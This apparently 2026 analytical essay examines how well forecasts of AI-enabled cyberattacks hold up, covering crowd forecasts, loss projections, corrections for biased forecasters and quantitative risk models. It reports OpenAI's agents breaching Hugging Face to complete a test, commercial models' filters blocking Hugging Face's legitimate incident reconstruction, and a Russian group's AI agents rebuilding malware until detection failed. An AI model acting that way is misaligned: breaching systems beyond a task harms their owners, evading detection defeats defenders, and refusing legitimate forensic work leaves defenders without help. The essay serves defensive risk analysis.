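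Three weeks later the NCSC reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is compatible with the earlier statement because the attackers were using old weaknesses. The May 2025 assessment had also judged it almost certain that AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. So far the assessment looks right about both discovery and attacks, although the weaknesses behind the recent rise may include more than missing updates. A security team that spent 2026 preparing only for newly discovered flaws would have neglected the old weaknesses that these attackers used.

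### Crowd forecasts of damage

RAND asked forecasters whether an AI-enabled attack by a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The crowd of 67 forecasters put the probability at 4% when the question closed. It resolved to "no", which gave the crowd a Brier score of 0.0016.

RAND's rule was loose about both AI and disruption. A phishing email written by AI could be enough if a credible report called the attack "AI-enabled" or something similar. An outage of two hours or a loss of more than a million dollars counted as significant. The rule was strict about the attacker, whom a government, a major security firm or a similar authority had to link to a state. It also excluded pure espionage and any country outside the G20's 19 national members.

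None of the three attacks meets every condition. The Chinese campaign was espionage, JadePuffer has no known link to a state, and the Hugging Face breach had no state behind it and came ten days too late. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI at every stage and targeted more than 20 organisations, but it was also stealing information, much of it from Ukraine, which isn't in the G20.

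Still, hackers with state ties cause two-hour outages fairly often, and the eligible countries included Russia, which was at war. Suppose, for illustration, that at least one such outage was 90% likely during the six months. The 4% forecast then implies only about a 4.4% chance that, if one occurred, anyone would credibly report AI's part in it. Under that assumption, the crowd was mostly forecasting what investigators would publish.

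Victims often can't see what part AI played in an attack. Anthropic knew about the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its models. Sysdig inferred that an agent was at work partly from the plain-language explanations in its code. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events but still didn't know which model had produced them. Attackers who run an open model on their own machines leave no records with an AI company, so a forecasting question that requires an attack to be publicly attributed to AI will tend to resolve "no" even if such attacks are common.

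A Metaculus question set a much higher threshold. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The page shows both 0.5% and 1% as the crowd's forecast, and the answer was "no". Either figure gives a nearly perfect Brier score. But so few cyberattacks of any kind have cost a billion dollars that the result is almost no evidence of how well the 84 forecasters understood AI.

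Another Metaculus question, *Will a large-scale cyberattack...* (2025), had a much vaguer rule. The forecast, from only three people, was a 19% chance that generative AI would play an important causal role in a large-scale cyberattack by the end of that year. The espionage campaign could qualify, since AI did most of the work, but 30 targets and a handful of break-ins may not be "large-scale". The forecast's Brier score is 0.66 if the campaign qualifies and 0.04 if it doesn't.

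The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, made a bolder prediction in 2025 that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this "partial" because the UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September 2026. The same entry also notes that no attack was shown to have triggered an emergency debate, so under a strict rule the prediction was false. One of its new predictions is that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make a model work) of a leading lab's closed model. Such a theft would be a clearly defined event, but the lab might not disclose it.

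### The LEAP panel's forecasts of losses

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, forecasts cybercrime losses in dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts from the round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They cover the losses that victims will report to the FBI under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

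Reported losses grew about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The last column extends that trend.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Trend since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The experts expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Even their rapid-progress forecast of $70 billion implies growth of only 22% a year, which is slower than in the past three years, when AI was much weaker. If the existing trend continued, losses in 2031 would be higher than $70 billion. The experts may be right to expect slower growth, since crime can't outgrow the economy forever and Chainalysis was wrong to assume in 2024 that ransom payments would keep rising. They also give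 a one-in-four chance that losses will reach at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

The FBI's total is also a poor measure of attacks by AI agents. It covers all cyber-enabled crime, and many panellists expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main driver of the increase. AI agents could greatly increase ransomware losses with little effect on the total that the panel was forecasting. Ransomware made up only about $12.5 million of the losses reported for 2024, and a hundredfold increase would add around $1.2 billion, or 6% of the 2025 total.

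Nobody can fully grade the comparison between the scenarios either, because at most one of them will happen. The slow scenario already looks dated on hacking, because models that take over Zero Energy unaided are doing more than assisting. The first useful check will be the FBI's figure for 2026. A total near $31 billion would be well above trend, although increased reporting could also produce it.

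LEAP also asked forecasters how likely it is that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure were among the causes forecasters named most often. The financial threshold is about ten times the cost of NotPetya, so a cyberattack might reach the death threshold first.

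### Why capability hasn't meant comparable damage

Attackers seldom want damage for its own sake. Spies do best when nobody notices them, and extortionists need a victim who can pay. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Human attackers' goals will therefore probably limit damage as much as before. Such goals didn't restrain OpenAI's agents, which breached Hugging Face only to get help with a test. The breach did limited harm partly because the agents' tasks didn't require more.

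Attackers also used to have less reason to use AI because old methods, such as buying stolen passwords, were cheap and good enough. That reasoning treats AI as an alternative to the old methods, but in 2026 attackers began using AI agents to carry out those methods more cheaply. In Martin's report on the rise since September, the NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial AI.

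Anthropic's 2026 report describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Neither method was new. In 2017, when Cylance asked its respondents about their own organisations, the most common concern was keeping software patched and updated, at 39%, and that answer has held up better than their answer about AI.

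The evidence on defence and detection is more mixed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, partly by using AI to sort through security alerts. AI agents then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, though Hugging Face had to use an open model for this because commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had published an account of it.

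AI companies can also ban attackers from their models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how hard Anthropic looked as well as how many attackers there were, and a ban doesn't stop someone who switches to an open model.

The Russian group shows how detection could get harder. Its agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, kept rebuilding it until it wasn't. Defenders used to gain some time with each new detection, because attackers had to write new tools by hand. Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted this burden back onto defenders, but one well-resourced group isn't enough to show that detection is failing in general.

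Of the three factors limiting AI-enabled attacks, the low cost of older methods has clearly become less of a constraint, and detection may be becoming less of one too. These changes support a higher forecast of how often attackers will use AI, but a smaller increase in forecasts of severe harm, because most attackers still want money or secrets and many defenders can still interrupt them.

### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

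The NCSC has since made a new forecast, and accounts of it already differ on the probability. Martin's report from 3 November quotes the agency as calling attacks with AI-powered malware "highly likely", which means 80% to 90%. The headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) uses "likely" for such attacks on UK infrastructure by 2028, which is one step lower on the yardstick. The headline of the NCSC's own *Cyber chief* (2026) describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and gives no probability.

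Horne also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase isn't on the yardstick, and he gave no number, so a grader would have to choose both the probability and how large a rise counts as unprecedented. The malware forecast has a date and a type of target, but the headlines don't define "AI-powered". If it includes malware that AI helped to write, a qualifying attack may already have happened unnoticed. If the malware has to make its own decisions once it is inside a power station or a hospital, 80% to 90% is a much bolder forecast.

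## Systematic errors and how to correct for them

Readers who have to act on a forecast like the NCSC's can adjust it if they know which way the forecaster tends to err. But forecasters expect too many spectacular attacks and too little growth in ordinary ones, so lowering every forecast would reduce the first error and make the second worse.

### Vivid events and steady growth

*Prediction in Cyber Security* (Roque, 2018) borrows a list of mental shortcuts from intelligence analysis. People give vivid, concrete evidence more weight than abstract figures, and they judge events more probable when examples come easily to mind. This probably helps explain why a panel of practitioners expected a worm within 90 days of the Log4j flaw. Evidence also continues to influence people after it has been discredited. The incident at the Oldsmar water plant may still make a lethal attack seem more likely,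 even though an employee probably caused the incident by mistake.

A reader can detect overreliance on a famous incident by removing it from the forecaster's argument and seeing how much support remains. Counting the incident as one event in a long record corrects the error. With NotPetya as the only catastrophic cyber attack since 1991, a second one tomorrow would raise the yearly rate from about 3% to about 6%, a large increase but far smaller than the news coverage would suggest.

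People forecasting growth tend to stay too close to the first number they see and to add where they should multiply. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025 and had been growing by about 27% a year. Adding another $5.7 billion every year gives $49 billion in 2030, while compounding at 27% gives $69 billion. It helps to convert any long forecast into a yearly growth rate and compare that with the past rate. A forecaster who expects slower growth should be able to give a good reason for it. There was one when more ransomware victims began refusing to pay, but the difficulty of the tasks was not a good enough reason for Cybench.

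### Headlines and dates

Many annual lists of predictions forecast more of whatever made headlines the year before. Kaspersky added destructive attacks to its list after 2022 and attacks on file-transfer software after 2023, a year late both times. An attack type usually makes headlines in an unusually bad year, and the next year is often closer to normal. Deloitte's forecast of monthly terabit-per-second DDoS attacks, made after the attack on Dyn, failed for this reason.

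A reader can easily spot this error by comparing the forecast with a list of the previous year's incidents. If nearly every prediction matches an incident on the list, the reader should replace last year's level with an average over several years and keep some of the budget for attacks that aren't on the list.

Forecasters who name the right threat often get the date wrong because they have worked out how an attack would happen, which is little help in predicting when someone will choose to carry it out. Predicting an attack "within two years" every year is a warning sign. Spreading the probability over time corrects for this error. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance of an attack within five years. If the risk is the same each year, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.4^(1/5), or 17%. There is then a 69% chance that nothing happens in the first two years, so two years without an attack would be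 no reason to drop the forecast.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, makes the same assumption of constant risk in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), to separate changes in forecasters' views from the effect of time passing. A 40% forecast for a calendar year should fall to 23% by the end of June if the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who still says 40% in July has become more worried. The assumption fails when the event depends on something that doesn't exist yet. Ransomware needed an anonymous way to collect payments, so its yearly risk was low until one existed.

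Long-range forecasts also deserve less trust when the forecaster has no advantage at short range. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2016) found that accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no short-range edge. A buyer can therefore test an expert on questions about the next quarter before paying for a forecast for 2031.

### Capability mistaken for harm

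People often treat a capability as harm because they can see only the demonstration. If all the evidence for a harm forecast comes from laboratory tests, the forecaster has guessed or omitted the steps that lead from capability to harm.

The correction is to ask for a probability at each step. Bright Line Watch asked experts how likely the US Justice Department was to announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure in 2027 or 2028. Assuming that happened, they gave a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. The group's combined estimate for charges without that assumption was 39%, which implies about a 49% chance of an announcement and only about a 3% chance of a conviction. Someone who heard that a prosecution was fairly likely could easily have overestimated the chance of a conviction more than tenfold.

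### Adversaries who adapt

More data would reduce these errors but couldn't remove them, because attackers react. Roque imagines an analyst who receives a sample of malicious software and has to predict how much damage it will do. The analyst's tools may have bugs, the method may be unsuitable, the analyst may make a mistake, and some facts may be impossible to find out. A weather forecaster has all those problems too, but a forecast doesn't change the weather. Malicious software may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. Its developers may change the next version because they believe defenders have found the current one, or as a precaution. Roque calls this "adversarial invalidation", which means that an opponent has made a method less useful.

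An invented example shows why this limits even a perfect analyst. Attackers can reach a company by email or by phone, and the company can defend only one route. An attack succeeds 10% of the time on an undefended route and 2% of the time on a defended one. The analyst correctly reports that most of last year's attacks came by email, so the company defends email. The attackers notice, switch to the phone and succeed 10% of the time. The company would do better to pick which route to defend at random each day, with equal odds, because attacks on either route would then succeed 6% of the time. But then the attackers have no reason to prefer one route, and nobody has a basis for predicting which they will use.

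Real attackers often take a while to notice a new defence, or still find enough victims who lack it, which is why models like EPSS work at all. The shift from email to voice phishing in Mandiant's investigations looks like adaptation, though the figures don't show why the attackers switched.

Forecasts of attackers' methods should therefore cover short periods, and forecasters should redo them whenever many defenders change what they do. Attackers' aims are more stable, since an extortionist wants money whatever the method. Roque also describes wargames, which organisers use to study how players make decisions rather than to predict a result. A company could have a team attack its planned defence before relying on a forecast that assumes attackers won't adapt. Roque points out that attackers face the same problems when they try to predict what defenders will do.

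### Y2K and forecasts that defeat themselves

Defenders can also make a forecast fail by acting on it. The best-known possible case is the Y2K bug, in which older programs that stored only the last two digits of the year could mistake 2000 for 1900. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found no convincing evidence that the problem was "well in hand". By September it was more confident about American industry but worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers. Failures there could cause shortages and even a mild downturn in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

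The Y2K bug caused hundreds of glitches, such as late Medicare payments and double-billed credit cards, but no serious disruption. There was no attacker who might have chosen to hold back, so the remaining explanations are that preparation worked or that the forecasters exaggerated.

The head of the International Y2K Cooperation Center said that the work of millions of people had "averted that crisis" (USINFO, 2000). The Senate committee judged in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary, but the committee had itself urged the effort.

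The same report contains good evidence of exaggeration. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips (small processors built into equipment) would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Countries that had spent less per person, including Italy, Spain and Russia, also had little trouble.

The committee offered several explanations for what happened in those countries. Those that started late had copied other countries' repairs, multinational companies had fixed their local operations, and some organisations had turned their clocks back. Others had switched to manual operation and kept extra staff on standby. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that less computerised countries had less to lose and more practice at coping with failures, an explanation that fits Russia better than Italy.

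Records of what happened with Y2K are also poor. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some there. In 2009, Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* found that no government, private or academic body had looked into the matter since the Senate report.

On this evidence, preparation probably prevented some of the problems forecast for the United States. The forecast for other countries was mostly wrong, because the committee knew too little about how much those countries depended on computers and how quickly they could make repairs.

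A forecast is self-defeating only if the predicted failure didn't happen and people had acted against that particular failure in time and on a large enough scale. If a forecast assumes no repairs and nearly everyone makes them, it is unresolved rather than wrong. The danger can also be measured directly. An engineer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and see what broke, and a security team can run a predicted attack against a copy of its network that lacks the new defence. If the attack fails there too, the defence doesn't explain why the predicted failure didn't happen.

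### Correcting pessimistic experts

Political scientists have a similar tendency to expect too much trouble, and Bright Line Watch has measured it. For *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little and the group checked forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for American democracy, with an average of 254 experts forecasting each. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. The Brier scores were:

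| | As stated | Adjusted for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Forecasting 22% every time, the rate at which the events happened, would also have scored 0.17. The unadjusted median was therefore no better than knowing that rate, although nobody knew it in advance. The experts' probabilities were too high, but the adjusted score is much better because they were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, one happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%.

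Little adjusted the experts' median forecasts with a smooth curve that relates them to how often events happened. He seems to have fitted the curve to the same events that he then scored, which would make the 0.10 look better than it should. New events are a fairer test. In *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), Bright Line Watch applied the curve to forecasts for 2025 and 2026. The curve lowered the estimated chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, from 50% to 14%. As of August 2026, the government had not suspended it.

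But senior officials did override normal procedures to pursue a critic of the president, an event to which the adjusted forecast gave only a 41% chance, against 67% on Metaculus. The adjusted forecast's Brier score on this question was 0.35, compared with 0.11 for Metaculus (lower is better). A curve fitted to calmer years will lower forecasts too much when such events become more common. The forecast period runs to the end of 2026, so a full comparison isn't possible yet.

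### The correction in log-odds

Cyber forecasters rarely have enough scored questions to fit a correction curve, but they can estimate a single shift in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. Applying the shift in log-odds keeps every corrected forecast between 0% and 100%, whereas subtracting 15 percentage points from a 10% forecast would give −5%.

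Suppose a forecaster gave every question in a set a 20% probability, and 5% of the events happened. The log-odds of 20% are ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39, and those of 5% are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. The shift is the difference, about −1.56. If the same forecaster later says 40%, the log-odds are −0.41. Adding the shift gives −1.96, and converting back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^1.96), or about 12%.

How precise that is depends on how many questions the set had. With 30 questions, 5% would be one and a half events, so the rate the grader sees can't be exactly 5%. The figures in the table are based on each event having a true 5% chance, independent of the others. The last column shows a more cautious method, in which the grader adds 20 imaginary questions on which the forecaster was perfectly calibrated, with four of the 20 events happening.

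| Events that happened, out of 30 | Chance of this result | Shift | A later 40% becomes | With 20 imaginary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | Infinite | 0% | 19% |
| 1 | 34% | −1.98 | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 26% | −1.25 | 16% | 27% |
| 3 | 13% | −0.81 | 23% | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | −0.49 | 29% | 34% |

Luck alone could give the same forecaster, facing the same risks, a corrected forecast of 0% or 29%. If one of 30 forecast events happens, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%, and the corrected forecast could be anywhere from 0.2% to 36%. The White Hat tournament was about this size, with one "yes" in 31 questions. Narrowing the corrected forecast to roughly 9% to 17% would take about 530 independent questions.

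Adding imaginary questions makes the result steadier but keeps it closer to the original 40%, so the result is too high in this example. The choice of 20 is a judgement, and a grader with good outside evidence that the forecaster exaggerates could add fewer.

Applying the same log-odds shift to every forecast may also be wrong, because the right correction may depend on how high the forecast is. The Bright Line Watch curve lowers 50% to 14%, a shift of −1.82, but it lowers 80% to 65%, a shift of only −0.77. Applying −1.56 to the 80% forecast would give 46%, which is far too low if the curve is right.

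### Whether the method transfers to cyber threats

The correction works on cyber forecasts only if the new questions resemble the old ones. The White Hat crowd overestimated dramatic attacks but underestimated ransomware in schools, so a correction learned from questions about dramatic attacks would make the ransomware forecasts worse. Bright Line Watch thinks its experts are probably too pessimistic about whether attempts to erode democracy will succeed, but it doesn't adjust those forecasts because it has no past data of that type.

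Correcting for a bias also requires that the forecasters gave probabilities, which most vendors don't do, and that they haven't changed their habits since. Forecasters who know that a reader will lower their probabilities may start to inflate them.

Outcomes also have to be visible, and intrusions are much easier to miss than the mostly public political events in the study. If 5% of the predicted attacks came to light but 10% happened, the right shift is −0.81, and the later 40% should become 23%, not 12%. Some of the apparent pessimism about cyber attacks may therefore come from attacks that nobody reported. Warnings that led people to prepare also make forecasts look too pessimistic. The grader should leave these warnings out, but only if they pass the test for a self-defeating forecast, because otherwise every false alarm could be excluded.

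Finally, the correction works only if attackers still behave much as they did when the grader collected the record. That is a reasonable assumption over a few months for frequent, routine events, such as attackers exploiting browser flaws, but a poor one after a new tool has made attacks cheaper, when forecasts that had looked too pessimistic may prove about right.

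## Deciding how much weight a forecast of AI agent attacks deserves

Correcting a forecaster's bias takes a record of scored probabilities, and hardly anyone who forecasts AI agent attacks has one. A company still has to set its budget. This procedure works with whatever evidence there is:

1. Classify the claim as a forecast of capability, use or harm.
2. Write resolution criteria for it.
3. Set a base rate from past events of the same kind.
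4. Adjust the base rate for trends that somebody has measured.
5. Discount the forecast for its source's record.
6. State the result as a range.
7. Compare the range with the cost of acting.

Many forecasts fail at step 2 because nobody could ever tell whether they came true. Such a forecast shouldn't change a budget, although the evidence behind it may still be useful.

### Four predictions for 2027

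In *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027*, Gibson (2026) writes that Kaspersky expects attacks by AI agents to "become commonplace". People would set the goals and supervise the model instead of doing each task themselves. The forecast is about how attackers will use AI, and the title gives a deadline of 2027, but "commonplace" could mean 2% of intrusions or half of them. Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated in 2026 was already using agents, so on a lenient reading the prediction came true before 2027 began.

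A testable version would be that in 2027, AI agents will carry out most of the steps in at least 10% of the intrusions that a named incident response firm investigates. The firm would have to agree beforehand to count the intrusions carried out mostly by agents.

TrendAI predicts that criminal markets will price hacked systems by their AI access by the end of 2027. Researchers can check this, but the prediction still needs a rule for how many markets must do it. Gibson also reports TrendAI's forecast that criminals will use stolen cloud accounts more often to run AI models at the owner's expense than to mine cryptocurrency, the most common use today. That comparison sets a clear threshold, but the forecast has no date of its own, and checking it requires a source that counts both kinds of abuse.

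The fourth prediction comes from Fortinet, another security company. Manky (2026), in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, expects AI to further reduce the time defenders have to assess newly disclosed flaws and protect their systems. A grader could check this against the median time between disclosure and the first attack, but a drop wouldn't show whether AI was the reason.

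| Prediction for 2027 | Kind | What is missing | Gradable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky: AI agent attacks become commonplace | Use | Threshold and source | No |
| TrendAI: criminal markets price systems by AI access | Use | Number of markets | Nearly |
| TrendAI: AI abuse overtakes cryptocurrency mining in stolen cloud accounts | Use | Date and source | After two additions |
| Fortinet: AI leaves defenders less time after a disclosure | Use | Size, source and a test of the cause | Only the change in time |

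None of the four forecasts predicts harm, so a company can't use them to estimate how much it stands to lose. Vladislav Tushkanov, who heads Kaspersky's AI research centre, says that exact predictions even a year ahead have become "nearly impossible". He may well be right, but a forecaster can express that doubt by giving a wide range instead of using a word like "commonplace", which hides it.

The next step, estimating the base rate, is harder because nobody has a reliable count of AI agent attacks. By May 2026, Kaspersky had identified more than 92,000 attacks that involved malicious or unwanted software disguised as popular AI services, but that figure doesn't show how many of the attackers used an AI agent.

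A company can avoid the problem by starting with the rate of serious attacks of every kind. It loses the same amount whether a person or an AI agent shuts down its factory, and there are better records of shutdowns than of the tools used to cause them. The forecast about AI then becomes a claim about how much that rate will rise.

The sources' track records also call for some caution. In November 2025, Trend Micro (2025), the company behind TrendAI, said that AI and automation were "now enabling" criminals to run entire campaigns autonomously, from scouting to extortion. The first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent, JadePuffer, came seven months later, and a person had still chosen the victim. Trend Micro's *Key Takeaways for Business Leaders* also predicted that ransomware would become "largely automated" in 2026, and one known case is far from enough to show that. TrendAI now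 expects criminals to "increasingly" hand entire intrusions to AI in 2027, so it is forecasting growth in something its parent had described as already happening a year earlier.

Fortinet deserves some credit for separating what researchers have demonstrated from what criminals are using. But its 2026 forecast of more automation and specialisation was hard to get wrong, and Manky's verdict that events "support" it is similarly hard to get wrong.

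### A worked case

Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to buy a precaution against attacks that would each cost it $50 million. It finds that 200 similar companies suffered 100 such attacks in five years. Over those 1,000 company-years, the base rate was 0.1 attacks per company per year.

The manufacturer's own history would be a much worse guide, because one attack in ten years also gives a rate of 0.1 per year, but with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.56.

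If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rate), where the rate is the average number of attacks per year. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is 9.5%. A vendor forecasts that AI will triple the rate, which would raise the chance to 26%. The precaution would cut the loss from an attack by 40%, or $20 million.

| | Old rate | Tripled rate |
|---|---|---|
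| Attacks per year | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 26% |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $4.8 million | $13.0 million |
| Value of the precaution | $1.9 million | $5.2 million |
| Net gain if it costs $1 million | $0.9 million | $4.2 million |
| Net gain if it costs $3 million | −$1.1 million | $2.2 million |

If the precaution costs $1 million, the manufacturer should buy it whether or not it believes the vendor's forecast, but at $3 million the decision depends on that forecast.

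Even then, the manufacturer only has to judge whether the rate will rise by at least 63%, to about 0.163, not whether it will exactly triple. At that rate, the chance of an attack is 15%, which is high enough for the $3 million precaution to pay for itself. An increase of about half, like the difference in losses between the LEAP panel's rapid and slow scenarios, would fall just short.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can assume that the rate will either triple or stay the same, and estimate the probability that the vendor is right. The precaution breaks even at a probability of about one in three. Kaspersky judged 64% of its own predictions over four years to be true, while a stricter reading of its 2025 list gave 25%. If the vendor had a similar record, and the manufacturer used those percentages as the chance that the rate triples, the precaution would be worth $4.0 million at 64% and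 $2.7 million at 25%. These weights are crude because they reflect how often a forecaster names trends correctly, not how well it estimates their size. For a source that has published enough probabilities, the log-odds correction is better.

Measured trends need similar care. AISI estimated that AI's hacking time horizon, the length of task it can complete, was doubling every 4.7 months, which implies growth of 5.9 times in a year. Multiplying the base rate by 5.9 to get a 45% chance of an attack would assume that attacks grow as fast as the time horizon, which the trend doesn't show. Step 4 requires a trend in attacks, such as insurance claims per thousand customers.

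The range of $1.9 million to $5.2 million also depends on AI changing only how often attacks happen. If attackers' agents learn to get around the precaution and it then cuts the loss by only 20%, it is worth $2.6 million at the tripled rate, so the manufacturer shouldn't pay $3 million for it. The extra attacks might also be less damaging than the old ones. If the rate triples but the average loss falls to $20 million, the precaution is worth $2.1 million, only slightly more than it was without accounting for AI.

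Other considerations favour buying. The table counts at most one loss a year, and counting repeated attacks would raise the higher value to $6 million. A company that couldn't survive a $50 million loss should also be willing to pay more than the expected saving, as people do when they insure a house.

### How formal risk models combine estimates

The tripling in this example came from an invented vendor. Researchers have tried to estimate such increases by dividing the question into parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, covering attacks that range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each one has the same basic form:

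Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the parts multiply, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in successful attacks. If AI brought in 50% more attackers, let each make 60% more attempts and raised the chance of success by a quarter, successful attacks would triple (1.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3). A 20% rise in each part would increase successful attacks by 73%, still enough to justify the manufacturer's $3 million precaution.

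The models divide an attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network, and an attacker must complete all of them. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did, and the models multiply these estimates to get the overall chance of success. Small errors therefore compound, and overestimating each of seven steps by 10% nearly doubles the final figure.

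Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk from attackers without useful help from AI, mostly using data a few years old. They then needed to know how much an AI system with a given test score would change each part of that risk. No data directly link test scores to these changes, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, uses expert judgement. Experts consider a task from Cybench or BountyBench (a test built on real software flaws), assume that an AI system can solve it and everything easier, and estimate what attackers could then do.

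The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and gave a second set of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which combines private estimates with rounds of feedback. A single model required 50 estimates from each expert, so the panel worked on only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies.

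To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attackers and their chance of success, while another expects no change in either. The first expects 4 times the damage and the second expects no change, so the average is 2.5 times, whereas averaging each part first would give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times.

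With the AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models. No single part of the models accounted for the increase in all seven, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause. It is therefore risky for defenders to plan for many more attempts while assuming that each will be as easy to stop as before.

In the other two models, which covered ransomware against large companies and espionage by top state hackers, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Part of this reduction may come from the method, because the estimators sometimes gave narrower, more even ranges than the original data. Cutting off a long tail of very large losses lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

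The human panel's estimates also had problems. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert, asked how much AI would help attackers, gave a number that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

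Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out any response by defenders and assumed that attackers could use AI without safeguards, and both choices tend to raise the estimates. Their models also have no setting above an AI system that can solve everything in the two tests, and by June 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached that level on one of them, Cybench.

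A workshop of 22 specialists found more general gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models treat their parts as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, and the two parts in any pair might rise and fall together. Checking a model against past attacks is difficult because sources disagree so much about the damage. It is also getting harder to estimate how much difference AI makes, because as criminals build it into their ordinary work, fewer recent attacks will show what they could have done without it.

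These models are most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two people forecast very different losses, they can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage, and then look for evidence on that part. The manufacturer could do the same for its $3 million decision by asking which of the multipliers it doubts.

### Panels simulated by language models

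Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight models, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of security specialists and having it answer as each one. On the ransomware model that both groups completed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human panel expected a much larger increase in risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The eight models that rely on simulated experts may therefore underestimate the increase in risk.

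In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested such panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking test, showed the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Across three tests, estimates from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates was off by 12 to 20 points.

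The panels were using real knowledge about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one test and below zero on the other two.

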